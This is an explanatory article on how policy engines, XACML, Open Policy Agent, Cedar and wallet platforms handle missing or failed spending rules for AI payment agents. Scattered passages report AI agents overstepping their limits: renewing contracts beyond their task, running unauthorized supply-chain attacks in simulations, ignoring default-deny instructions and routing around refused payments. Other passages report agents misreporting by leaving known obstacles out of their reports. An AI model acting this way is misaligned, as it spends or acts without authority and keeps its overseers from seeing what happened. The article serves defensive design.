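# Fail-secure defaults for AI agents joining financial systems

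## What does it mean for an AI agent that handles money to fail secure?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, and some companies now let agents pay bills, buy services or move funds. An agent that handles money needs spending rules, a source of money, credentials, and a person who decides whatever the rules leave open. The system around an agent fails secure (engineers also say it fails closed) when it refuses a payment because one of these is missing or broken. It fails open when it lets the payment go ahead anyway. The difference matters most during onboarding, the steps between creating an agent and letting it move real money, because something the agent needs is missing until those steps are finished. PolicyLayer's *What is Agent Onboarding?*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists the steps as setting up a wallet, rules and an identity, adding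 a little money, and running test transactions.

### An invoice for $4,800

Suppose a company's accounts-payable agent receives a $4,800 invoice from a packaging supplier. The agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and requests the payment. The request goes first to a policy engine, a program that checks each requested payment against the company's policy. The policy is a set of machine-readable rules that specify which payments the agent may make, to whom and up to what amount. This company's policy lets the agent pay up to $1,000 on its own to any supplier on an allowlist (a list of permitted recipients). People must approve payments between $1,000 and $10,000.

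The engine can return allow, deny or hold. For this invoice it returns hold, which suspends the payment until someone approves or rejects it or the time limit passes. An enforcement point, which every payment must pass through, then carries out the decision.

The approval route for a held payment sets which people must approve it, how many of them must agree, and by when. Here, the route requires a quorum of two of the three finance managers within two working days. Once they agree, the money leaves the funding vault, which is the account or wallet the agent pays from. The credential vault is a service that stores keys and passwords, not money. It issues or uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent can submit a payment without seeing the bank password.

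### Permission rather than exclusion

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder at MIT, sets out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. Nobody has access to anything until some condition grants it, and the designer has to justify allowing access rather than denying it. Security engineers call this default deny. In a payment system, it means the engine refuses any payment that no rule permits.

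Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that a faulty permission mechanism tends to fail by refusing, which people detect quickly, while a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to fail by allowing, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Suppose a clerk accidentally leaves the packaging supplier off the allowlist. The engine refuses the $4,800 payment, the supplier calls about its money, and somebody corrects the list. Now suppose the agent could instead pay anyone not on a blocklist, and the clerk misspelled the name of a known fraudster. The fraudster's invoice goes through, and ordinary work does not reveal the error, because payments to honest suppliers go through whether or not the fraudster's name is spelled correctly.

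This is only a tendency, though. If a clerk sets a permission's upper limit at $100,000 instead of $10,000, the mistake can stay hidden for as long as a misspelled blocklist entry. Default deny protects a company much less against overly generous rules than against missing ones. Saltzer and Schroeder present all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one calls for a careful review, which may find that the breach does not matter.

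The name "fail-safe defaults" causes some confusion because "fail safe" has a different meaning elsewhere in engineering. A fail-safe device moves to whichever state does the least harm when it breaks. For example, the arm of a railway semaphore drops to "danger" if its cable snaps. A door in a burning building should fail open so that people can get out and firefighters can get in. Fail secure means that a failure doesn't give anyone unauthorized access, so the same door should lock. Sometimes a designer can meet both goals. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which insiders may use in an emergency but outsiders cannot use to enter.

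When the engine refuses the $4,800, the company keeps its money and the supplier waits. For most invoices, refusing is both secure and harmless because the company can still pay tomorrow. By contrast, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, lists sending funds among the effects that may be difficult to contain or reverse. Refusing is still secure but can cause harm when lateness itself does damage, as it can with wages or an insurance premium.

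### Three conditions that look alike

"There was no rule for it" can describe three quite different situations, and people often run them together.

The simplest case is that no policy exists. The company has created the agent and linked the bank account, but the invoice arrives the day before it planned to write the policy. The engine has nothing to check the request against. It will send the $4,800 if it was built to allow any payment that no rule forbids, and hold the money if it was built to allow only payments that a rule permits. A blank policy is also ambiguous. One administrator may leave it blank to mean "no limits" and another because she hasn't written it yet, and the software cannot tell the difference. If the system refuses payments when the policy is blank, an administrator who wants no limits has to write that down.

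A policy may also exist but have no rule that matches. The allowlist and both limits are in force, but nobody has added the new packaging supplier. The rules cover only listed suppliers, so none applies to this invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle addresses this case most directly, since they expected the designers of a large system to give some objects too little thought. This may well be the most common of the three cases in a running business, and the company often wants a refusal here because an invoice from an unknown supplier may be fraudulent.

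Finally, the engine may be unable to evaluate a rule. The supplier is on the list, but the policy also caps payments to any one supplier at $20,000 a month. To apply the cap, the engine must look up how much this supplier has already received, and the company's ledger does not respond. The outcome can then depend on how the rule happens to be worded. If the rule is a prohibition ("refuse when the total exceeds $20,000"), a missing total may not trigger a refusal, and the invoice goes on to the finance managers as though it had passed. If the rule is a permission ("proceed when the total is at most $20,000"), the invoice cannot proceed without a total.

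Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, comes closer than fail-safe defaults to explicitly covering a ledger that doesn't respond. It requires a check of every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder extend it beyond normal operation to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. An agent that goes live before its policy does has a gap at initialization, and an agent that keeps paying during a ledger outage has one at recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A programmer might take that shortcut by having the agent use yesterday's total when the ledger is down. If the company paid this supplier $18,000 this morning, yesterday's total would not include it, so the agent would let the $4,800 through and take the month to $22,800.

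All three conditions can produce the same log entry, "denied", but different people have to fix them. If the policy is missing, someone with authority over spending has to write one. If the supplier is unlisted, someone has to decide whether the company wants to pay it. If the ledger isn't responding, an engineer has to fix it, and then the agent can resubmit the same request. OpenAI advises that when a system blocks a task, operators should learn which boundary stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception.

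None of this helps if the engine runs in observation-only mode, in which it records its decisions but blocks nothing. The $4,800 payment then still reaches the supplier, even if the policy is complete and correct and the log shows a refusal.

### Why an agent makes the gap worse

Conventional payment software also encounters cases its rules don't cover, but it usually stops when it does. OpenAI compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and vendor record, and escalates if something looks unusual. Conventional software applies fixed validation rules and halts when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is incomplete. Companies buy agents for this adaptability, but it can also lead an agent to continue when conventional software would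 have halted.

The guide illustrates this with an invoice agent that finds the company's document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The policy may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which has legal consequences and isn't part of the agent's assigned job. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask, and fixed software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewal supports its task and try to pay.

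The case is hypothetical, and OpenAI sells the technology that it describes. It still exposes a weakness that default deny does not fix, because the rules allow the payment. If the allowlist includes the signing service at $900 a year, the policy from the invoice example lets the agent renew without asking anyone, since that policy covers payees and amounts but not purpose. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and adding an approval step that does not depend on the agent. Routine invoices would then proceed, but a person would have to approve a new commitment.

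Research on agents outside accounts payable supports the same conclusion. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer its scope from context, and it can complete the task but do damage by taking steps that serve the goal but that the user never authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this behavior, describes the risk as one of authorization, not capability. If so, greater capability alone will not remove it. The paper also reports a problem with measuring the behavior. When testers write the authorized scope into the prompt, the agent can match the text instead of inferring its boundaries. A company that spells out every limit when testing a payment agent therefore learns little about what the agent will do when limits are unstated.

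In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised one agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went further. In one of those 7, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which looks helpful but which the task never authorized. Because the actions were scripted, 7 in 18 is not an estimate of how often real agents overreach. The task required some of the spending actions but not others, so a rule that simply allows or forbids "spending" would either let through payments that the task did not call for or block payments that it needed.

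### Putting the refusal outside the model

Developers train models to keep to their instructions, but the results vary between versions and tests, so a company may not be able to solve this through its choice of model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0% of cases. Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it fell short on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that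 the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission.

GPT-6 Astra did much worse in simulated cybersecurity scenarios that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. It completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because nothing explicitly forbade it, which is the logic of a blocklist. In others it continued despite an explicit default-deny instruction that anything not listed as in scope was out of bounds. The scenarios simulated attacks, not payments, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of the simulation may have affected some of its behavior. Even so, the result is evidence against keeping a spending limit only in a prompt.

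Jain described a tension between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets friction. An accounts-payable agent that gives up at the first mismatch between an invoice and a purchase order is not much use. If a policy engine handles refusals, the company can have both a persistent agent and a fixed limit. OpenAI's guide similarly recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. Payment actions should therefore enforce the thresholds, and advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews the first, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

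A persistent agent that meets a refusal may, however, look for another way to finish the job. If it also has a browser with a saved company card, it could still pay the $4,800 that the policy engine refused, so every payment has to pass through the enforcement point. The agent's own account of events is also a weak safeguard. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A refused payment is such an obstacle, so the policy engine, not the agent, should record it.

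The engine outside the agent can also miss a payment it should refuse, because it works only from the information it receives. If the agent submits the subscription renewal as an ordinary invoice, a rule about new commitments may never apply. The approvers are then the remaining safeguard, an example of what Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because when different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The agent's request is one key to the $4,800 and the managers' approval is the other, so an agent that can edit its own policy or approve its own held payments holds both.

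## How does a policy engine turn a missing rule into a refusal?

Under default deny, the engine refuses whatever no rule permits, so nobody has to foresee the packaging supplier's invoice and write a rule against it. In a real system, though, the engine may be unable to read a fact that a rule depends on, or may not answer at all, and the program waiting for its answer may then pay anyway.

### From request to payment

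*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the standards consortium OASIS, defines a language for access rules and describes in detail how the programs that apply them must behave. XACML covers access of every sort, but its main parts match those of a payment system. Its "policy decision point" is the policy engine, and its "policy enforcement point" is the enforcement point.

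When the agent requests the $4,800 payment, the enforcement point holds the request and queries the engine for a decision. Another component puts the request into a standard form and collects the facts the rules use ("attributes" in XACML), such as the amount, the supplier's status and the total paid to that supplier this month.

The engine then tests the rules. Each rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny. It can also have a target, which describes the requests the rule covers, and a condition. For example, a rule might have supplier payments as its target, "the supplier is on the allowlist" as its condition and Permit as its effect. If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. If the target doesn't match or the condition is false, the rule does not apply to the request.

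Rules may conflict, as when the allowlist permits a payment that the monthly cap forbids. The engine then needs a fixed way to reach one result, known in XACML as a combining algorithm. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny overrides any number of Permits. Permit-overrides does the reverse, and first-applicable uses the result of the first rule in the list that applies. A company can therefore change which invoices it pays by changing the combining algorithm, even if the rules stay the same.

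Finally, the enforcement point carries out the result. XACML has no result called hold, but a company can get the same effect with an obligation, an instruction the engine attaches to its result. For this invoice, the engine could return Permit with an obligation to get approval from two finance managers first. An enforcement point that denies by default releases the money only if it recognizes the obligation and can and will carry it out.

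### Default deny as a formula

Let P be the company's permissions, F its prohibitions and r a payment request. Default deny, with prohibitions taking priority, is then:

allow(r) ⇔ (some p in P matches r) and (no f in F matches r)

The engine allows the payment only if at least one permission matches it and no prohibition does. If the company has written no policy, there are no permissions to match, so the engine refuses every request. It also refuses the packaging supplier's invoices if a policy exists but none of its permissions cover that supplier.

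A blocklist uses only the second half of the formula, which requires that no rule f in F match request r. When F is empty, this condition is true for every request, so a blank policy approves every payment.

Under this formula, default deny turns a missing permission into a refusal but does not guard against a missing prohibition. If the clerk adds the supplier but forgets the $20,000 monthly cap, a permission matches and no prohibition does, so the engine allows payments above the intended cap.

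The formula also assumes that the engine can tell whether each rule matches. When the ledger is down, the engine cannot tell whether the cap applies, so the formula's second half is neither true nor false. Somebody has to decide in advance how the engine handles this. If it treats "unknown" as "does not match", it refuses the payment when it cannot check a permission, but can let the payment through when it cannot check a prohibition.

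### Four answers instead of two

An XACML policy engine returns one of four results. Permit and Deny mean the engine reached a decision from the rules. NotApplicable means it found no rule or policy that applied to the request. Indeterminate means it could not reach a decision, for instance because a lookup failed or a policy contained a syntax error.

An engine that could answer only yes or no would have to report a ledger outage as one or the other, and the enforcement point could not distinguish a "no" caused by the outage from a real decision against the supplier. An Indeterminate result makes that distinction, and it can include a status code for a missing attribute and a list of the facts the engine needs. The enforcement point may then add those facts and resubmit the request. The engine must not list a fact that the request already supplied, which prevents the two programs from repeating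 the same exchange forever.

A NotApplicable result can mean that one rule is missing or that the whole policy is. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps all four results and specifies that an engine with no policy to start from returns NotApplicable to every request. An engine with an otherwise complete policy that omits one supplier can return the same result, so an administrator who sees NotApplicable in the log still has to find out which is missing.

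Inside the engine, XACML also records whether a broken rule could have produced a Permit, a Deny or either. Suppose the allowlist rule permits the $4,800 and a second permission, for urgent orders, fails with an error. Under deny-overrides the result is still Permit, because the broken rule could only have permitted the payment. If the monthly cap fails this way instead, the result is Indeterminate, because a working cap might have denied the payment. A broken cap on travel bookings would have no effect, since the engine ignores rules whose target does not match the request.

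These precautions work only if the engine detects a problem, and under XACML's default settings it may not. An error while reading an attribute gives Indeterminate. If the lookup works but finds no value, the engine gets an empty collection, and a target that needs a value from it doesn't match. Suppose a prohibition targets suppliers with the status "suspended". If the supplier database crashes, the engine gets an error and returns Indeterminate for the prohibition. If the database responds but nobody filled in the status field, the prohibition doesn't apply and the permission stands. To prevent this, the policy's author has to set MustBePresent to true, which makes a missing value give Indeterminate as well.

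OASIS gives a similar warning about a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the engine has no information about the person's credit status, it may grant access that the policy's author meant to refuse. In some systems, the person can use privacy controls to withhold that information. Some authorities recommend avoiding such negative rules. OASIS keeps them because they can be very efficient, but advises using them with care.

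### Deny-biased and permit-biased enforcement points

The enforcement point must also handle NotApplicable and Indeterminate results. XACML defines a base enforcement point whose behavior in both cases is undefined, so two products can follow the standard and treat the same invoice in opposite ways. It also defines a deny-biased version, which refuses access unless the result is Permit, and a permit-biased version, which grants access unless the result is Deny.

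For the $4,800 invoice, they behave as follows.

| What has gone wrong | What the engine returns | Deny-biased enforcement point | Permit-biased enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no policy | NotApplicable | Refuses | Pays $4,800 |
| The policy has no rule that matches this supplier | NotApplicable | Refuses | Pays $4,800 |
| The engine gets an error when it reads the supplier's record | Indeterminate | Refuses | Pays $4,800 |
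| The enforcement point cannot reach the engine | Nothing | Refuses | Pays $4,800 |

The last row goes slightly beyond the standard, which defines the two biases only for results that arrive, not for a missing reply. The outcomes shown follow from the same logic, since the deny-biased version pays only if it receives a Permit and the permit-biased version refuses only if it receives a Deny. OASIS advises that a properly designed system should not reach a wrong decision because an attacker deleted a message. OASIS also writes in its advice that an enforcement point must deny access without an explicit Permit, which contradicts its own definition of the permit-biased version. A company should therefore check which version a product uses rather than rely on a brochure that mentions XACML.

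In all four permit-biased cases, the payment goes out without the finance managers seeing the invoice, because a rule has to send it to them and no rule took effect. Approval can fail even when the engine works. If the engine returns Permit with an obligation to get two approvals, a deny-biased enforcement point that does not recognize the obligation refuses the payment, while a permit-biased one makes it because the result was not Deny.

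Permit bias suits a website where most pages are public, and OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit. OASIS considers this safe only in a closed environment, where every program is guaranteed to phrase its requests exactly as the policies expect. Otherwise, a prohibition can fail to apply because of a small difference in spelling. A rule against "Acme Packaging Ltd" may not match "ACME Packaging Limited", and a payment agent that copies names from invoices will produce both.

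A company can rely less on the enforcement point by making the engine give a definite answer. XACML's deny-unless-permit combining algorithm does this by returning Permit if any rule does and Deny otherwise. The results in the first three rows of the table then become Deny, so even a permit-biased enforcement point refuses. The fourth row does not change, because an unreachable engine cannot return Deny.

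Despite its name, deny-unless-permit lets a single Permit override any number of Denies, so if the company places the allowlist permission and the monthly cap side by side under it, the cap never blocks a payment. It is safer to combine the rules with deny-overrides first, then use deny-unless-permit to convert that one result into Permit or Deny. The enforcement point receives the same Deny for an outage and for a forbidden payment, so the engine should log the reason separately.

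### When Open Policy Agent returns "undefined"

Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine that works with widely used infrastructure software such as Kubernetes and Terraform. Companies write its policies in a language called Rego. A typical policy has a rule named "allow", which is true when its conditions hold. If they don't hold and the policy's author hasn't set a default, the rule is undefined rather than false, meaning it has no value.

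Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows the remedy, the line `default allow := false`. In the example, the rules depend on three request fields, but the request lacks two and has the third in an unexpected format. With the default in place, the engine returns false.

Without that line, the outcome depends on the calling program. One programmer may write "pay if allow is true", and another "refuse if allow is false, otherwise pay". The two programs behave identically whenever "allow" has a value. When the $4,800 request arrives without a supplier number, "allow" is undefined, so the first program refuses and the second pays. The second programmer has built a permit-biased enforcement point, probably without meaning to.

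In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) list a missing default among the recurring faults in policies written by language models. They warn that it can silently grant access, depending on how the enforcement point handles an undefined result. Syntax checks and compilation do not catch the fault, because a Rego policy without a default is valid.

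A default applies only to the rule it names. Suppose the company writes the monthly cap as a separate rule called "deny", and the calling program pays if "allow" is true and "deny" is not. If a request meets the conditions for "allow" but lacks the month's total, "deny" is undefined and the program pays, even though "allow" defaults to false.

Some systems translate the engine's output before the calling program sees it. An early version of a component in ONAP, an open-source project for automating telecom networks, converted Open Policy Agent's responses into PERMIT, DENY and INDETERMINATE. The project later dropped the conversion to support the engine's native output, which leaves each caller to interpret it. In HashiCorp's policy language, Sentinel, a policy counts as false if its main rule is undefined, and the host program can still find out that an undefined value was the cause. This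 design is better for payments because a caller that doesn't check for undefined values still gets a refusal.

### Cedar skips a rule that fails

Companies already use the policy language Cedar to control AI agents. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes its use in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, where Cedar rules determine which tools an agent may call and can depend on the details of each call. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, likewise blocks any tool that no Cedar rule permits.

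In Cedar, each rule is a policy of one of two types, permit or forbid. If any forbid policy is true, the result is Deny. Otherwise, the result is Allow if at least one permit policy is true, and Deny if none is. This is exactly the default-deny formula, and according to Cedar's documentation, an empty set of policies gives Deny. A company that goes live before it writes any rules is therefore safe from the first failure in the table, even if its enforcement point is permit-biased.

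Cedar is less strict about errors. If a policy raises an error during evaluation, Cedar skips it and decides on the basis of the others. Skipping a broken permit policy can only remove a reason to pay. Skipping a broken forbid policy can release money, as in this example:

- A permit policy lets the agent pay listed suppliers up to $10,000.
- A forbid policy blocks any payment that would take a supplier's monthly total above $20,000.
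- The company has already paid the packaging supplier $18,000 this month, so the forbid policy should block the $4,800.
- The ledger goes down, and the payment program sends the request without the monthly total.

The forbid policy raises an error because a value it reads is missing. Cedar skips that policy, finds that the permit policy is true, and returns Allow. A deny-biased enforcement point doesn't help, because it receives an ordinary Allow. Under XACML's deny-overrides, the same error would have produced Indeterminate, and a deny-biased enforcement point would have refused the request.

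The cloud computing blog One Cloud Please describes a similar case. A forbid policy depended on a field recording whether a call came from the administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the program left the field out instead of setting it to false. Without the field, the forbid policy failed, so Cedar allowed a call it should have blocked.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error but decided against it. They worried that an application running well on 100 policies might suddenly refuse everything because the 101st contained a mistake. They also point out that Cedar's response lists the policies that failed, so an application can inspect the list and override the result.

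The objection is strong for a company that pays wages through the engine, but weaker for ordinary invoices, which can wait. Cedar's designers were also comparing two extremes, and XACML's treatment falls between them, because a broken permission does not cancel a valid one and a broken prohibition affects only the requests it covers. A company using Cedar can come close to this, but it has to program its enforcement point to read the list of failed policies and hold any payment for which a forbid policy failed.

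The company can also reword the cap to forbid the payment *unless* the monthly total is present and the new total is at most $20,000. If the total is missing, the exception is false and the prohibition applies. Cedar's validator, a program that compares policies with a description of the expected data, can catch the unsafe wording before anyone uses it. It flags any policy that reads an optional value without first checking that the value exists. Cedar guarantees that policies that pass will cause no runtime errors, but only if the requests and data also fit the description. If the company described the monthly total as always present and the payment program omits it during an outage, the guarantee no longer holds.

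The developers also use Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify properties of a formal model of Cedar. One property they advertise is that a single forbid policy "evaluating to true" results in a Deny. A forbid policy that raises an error has not evaluated to true, so Cedar can let the $4,800 through without violating this property.

### Faramesh and the check that no action can avoid

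XACML leaves the choice of bias to whoever builds the enforcement point. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) proposes removing that choice for AI agents. The paper, from a company also called Faramesh, describes a mandatory check between an agent's reasoning and any action it takes in the world. The check takes the proposed action, the policy and the current state of the system, and returns PERMIT, DEFER (a hold) or DENY.

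Two of the paper's requirements apply to missing controls. The first is that the result must be DENY or DEFER if a failure, a timeout or missing context prevents the check from reaching a decision. The second forbids any action with outside effects unless the check has evaluated it. Together they rule out the table's entire permit-biased column. They would also rule out Cedar's Allow in the ledger example, if the system recognizes the missing total as missing context.

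These guarantees are requirements that hold by definition, since Fatmi counts a system as conforming only if no action can avoid the check. A buyer can test a product against this definition, but it does not prove that any product passes. Another guarantee is that identical inputs always give identical decisions, but its formal statement equates an expression with itself. That is true of any mathematical function, so it proves nothing about the software.

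Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 computer. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, it denied or deferred the action every time. The prototype issues a signed approval tied to one specific action, and the program that carries out actions rejects anything without a valid approval. It blocked all 10,000 direct calls that skipped the check and all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a new action. Each approval also records the policy version and the state of the system at the time of the decision, and the prototype blocked all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. The check usually took about 2 milliseconds, and under 10 in 95% of cases, so speed is a weak reason to leave it out of a payment system.

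Fatmi reports coverage of 0.9993 for normal operation, where coverage is the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid approval. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without one, although none succeeded in the bypass tests. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. The measure may count blocked attempts as executions, but as defined it does not support a claim that nothing executes without approval.

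The paper's broader claims rest on argument. Fatmi argues that existing tools cannot provide this kind of check, and supports this by comparing where the approaches act, not how they perform. The comparison understates what these tools can do. Fatmi describes Cedar as deciding on "static principals, actions, and resources", yet AWS already applies Cedar rules to the details of individual tool calls. XACML's deny-biased enforcement point also provides much of the fail-closed behavior, though not the signed approvals.

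For a company's own payments, the most important assumption is that whatever carries out an action does so only if the check permits it. Fatmi's test program met this assumption because he built it to reject unsigned requests. A supplier's website doesn't require that signature, so the results do not cover an agent that pays there with a saved company card. The paper also allows an observation-only "shadow mode", which contradicts its rule that an action executes only on PERMIT.

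## What do wallet platforms do when no policy has been set?

A wallet platform stores the private keys that control digital money and signs transactions with them. Some now offer wallets designed for AI agents. Once a signed transaction is on a blockchain (a ledger shared among many computers), the platform cannot take the money back, so its policy engine has to block unwanted payments before the platform signs them.

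Suppose the company wants to pay its packaging supplier 4,800 USDC instead of sending $4,800 by bank transfer. USDC is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The company has created and funded a wallet and given the agent access, but nobody has written a policy. Some platforms would make this payment, others would refuse it, and one would make it only if somebody had already approved the supplier's address.

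### Before anyone writes a rule

DFNS, which provides wallets to other businesses, allows every transaction if the customer has configured no policies, according to its *Policies API* reference page (November 2026). Solana described the same behavior on its Developer Platform in August 2026 and called it "default allow". A month later Solana's *Wallets*, the index to that part of the documentation, no longer listed a page on policies, so the default may have changed.

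Other platforms refuse requests by default. Turnkey's *Policy overview* (May 2026) requires a rule allowing almost every action, unless a quorum of the organization's "root" users takes it. Ripple's *Manage policies via the console* (October 2026) describes new wallets as deposit-only. Before a new wallet can send USDC to the supplier, someone must set a limit for USDC, allow outgoing transactions and add the supplier to the address book.

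At Cobo, an agent works under a "pact", which combines rules with conditions that end the agent's access, for example after 12 transactions or 90 days. Cobo's engine denies any operation the pact's rules don't cover (December 2026). Cobo does not discuss a pact with no rules, but by that wording the engine would deny every operation.

As of August 2026, Fireblocks, a platform for holding and moving digital assets, gives every new workspace five default rules. One allows transfers of any amount of any asset to any address the company has approved (whitelisted). Three more cover unique tokens, calls to approved programs on a blockchain, and transactions that let such programs withdraw funds. The last rule blocks whatever no other rule allows. If the company has approved no address, the permissive rules have no effect and the 4,800 USDC stays in the wallet. Once somebody approves the packaging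 supplier's address, the rules allow a payment of any size to it, even 4.8 million USDC.

Circle, which issues USDC, limits the amount instead. If no custom limit applies, its agent wallets can move up to 100 USDC a month (December 2026). Circle therefore rejects the invoice but would let through a $30 subscription. This is a sensible compromise for onboarding, because a new customer can run a small test payment and loses little if it forgets to set a limit. However, the default caps only USDC and EURC, a euro stablecoin, and does not restrict who receives the money. It also applies on any blockchain without a custom limit, and Circle does not make clear whether an agent active on five blockchains can move 100 USDC in total or 500.

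### Two answers that changed

The default on Coinbase's developer platform is harder to determine. In June 2026, Coinbase's *Policy Engine* guide stated that the engine rejects a request if no rule matches, and called this a "fail-secure default". The API reference, also titled *Policy Engine*, added that the engine rejects a request when it has no further policies to check. A reader would reasonably conclude that a wallet without a policy rejects every request.

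By 18 November, Coinbase had narrowed the statement. If no rule matches a request, the engine rejects it when some rule targets that kind of operation and otherwise accepts it. A wallet without a policy has no rules, so under this wording the engine accepts the 4,800 USDC transfer.

Coinbase may have changed the software or corrected a description that was always wrong. The June reference supports the second explanation, because in it Coinbase told developers to write a rejection rule to stop a wallet from signing an arbitrary hash (a short code that can stand for a transaction). That rule would be unnecessary if the engine already rejected every operation without a matching rule.

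Privy, another wallet provider, has also rewritten its documentation. In May 2025, according to Privy's *Policy engine*, new wallets started with a "null" policy that allowed all requests. A company that attached a policy chose whether to allow or deny requests that matched no rule. In Privy's *Overview* (September 2026), that choice is gone, and a wallet with a policy denies any request that no rule allows. The new page still treats policies as optional but does not cover wallets without one, so a company should assume that those wallets still allow all requests until a test shows otherwise.

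The table sets out what each company documents about its own product. "Not stated" means that its policy guide does not cover the case.

| Platform and date of documentation | No policy at all | Policy but no matching rule | Rule that cannot be evaluated | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNS, Nov 2026 | Allows everything | Allows | Amount and recipient rules trigger, so the platform blocks or holds; administrators can let payments skip failed screening | People with permission to change policies; users of delegated wallets |
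| Fireblocks, Aug 2026 | Allows any amount to approved addresses, blocks the rest | Blocks | Not stated | Owner and administrators, if an approval group agrees |
| Turnkey, May 2026 | Denies, with a few exceptions | Denies, with the same exceptions | Not stated | A quorum of root users |
| Ripple, Oct 2026 | Blocks outgoing transfers | Blocks | Not stated | Owners and administrators, by changing rules; some operations bypass policies |
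| Cobo, Dec 2026 | Denies, by the wording of its general rule | Denies | A condition on an unreadable field does not match; dollar conditions do not apply to tokens without a price | The owner, for payments that a rule sends for review |
| Coinbase, Nov 2026 | Accepts, by the wording of its general rule | Rejects if any rule targets the operation, otherwise accepts | Not stated | Anyone who can change or pause policies |
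| Privy, Sept 2026 | Not stated; allowed everything in May 2025 | Denies | Stops the payment if a simulation fails; otherwise not stated | Anyone who can change the policy |
| Circle, Dec 2026 | Allows up to 100 USDC a month | Applies the same cap where no custom limit exists | Not stated | Anyone who can request a change and read the emailed code |

### Policies that cover only some operations

Platforms differ in how they treat wallet operations that a policy leaves out. Coinbase, for example, offers one operation that signs a transaction and another that signs it and submits it to the blockchain. Suppose the company caps the first at $1,000 but forgets to cap the second. If the agent uses the second operation for the 4,800 USDC, no rule targets the request, so under the November wording the engine accepts it.

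If a policy has no rule for an operation, Privy's engine denies every use of it. A developer who wants to allow every use has to write an "allow all" rule for that operation. Forgetting a rule can stop the agent from working, but somebody is likely to notice that on the first day.

Platforms differ in the same way when a policy leaves out an asset. Ripple requires a separate limit for each asset, so a wallet with a limit only for USDC cannot send any other token, and an approval rule alone is not enough to allow it. DFNS offers a rule with a separate limit for each listed asset, but a transfer of an unlisted asset does not trigger it. If the company lists USDC and forgets a second token, the agent can send any amount of that token unless another rule stops it.

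Adding a rule can loosen a policy. On Ripple's platform, a rule that names a particular user, destination or API credential (the key that a program uses to identify itself) replaces the general rules for any payment it matches. Suppose a wallet has general limits of 1,000 USDC per payment and 20,000 USDC a month, and an administrator adds a limit of 10,000 USDC per payment for the agent's credential. A 4,800 USDC payment by the agent now passes, as intended, but the monthly cap no longer applies to the agent. Ripple's console warns the administrator when a rule overrides others, and Ripple advises setting each general limit again for the specific user, destination or credential.

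### How DFNS holds two opposite defaults

DFNS lets every payment through when a customer has set no rules, because its rules can only restrict payments, not grant permission. When a rule triggers, the platform blocks the transaction, sends it for approval or, for some screening rules, just reports the result. If DFNS cannot read the inputs to an amount or recipient rule, it treats the rule as triggered and stops the payment. DFNS calls this failing closed, but it protects a payment only if such a rule exists.

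Suppose the company's only rule sends payments of $1,000 or more for approval, and market prices become unavailable. DFNS cannot value the 4,800 USDC payment, so it sends it to the finance managers for approval. It does the same with a $12 payment, which it cannot value either. If an administrator deletes the rule to clear the backlog, later payments go out without approval, including one for $400,000. Cedar does the opposite in both cases. It refuses every request when it has no rules, but it skips a prohibition that it cannot evaluate.

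DFNS's limits on cumulative spending are even stricter. They trigger if the chosen period, which can last up to 30 days, includes just one wallet transaction that DFNS cannot value. A single transfer of a token without a price could therefore hold up the wallet's payments for a month.

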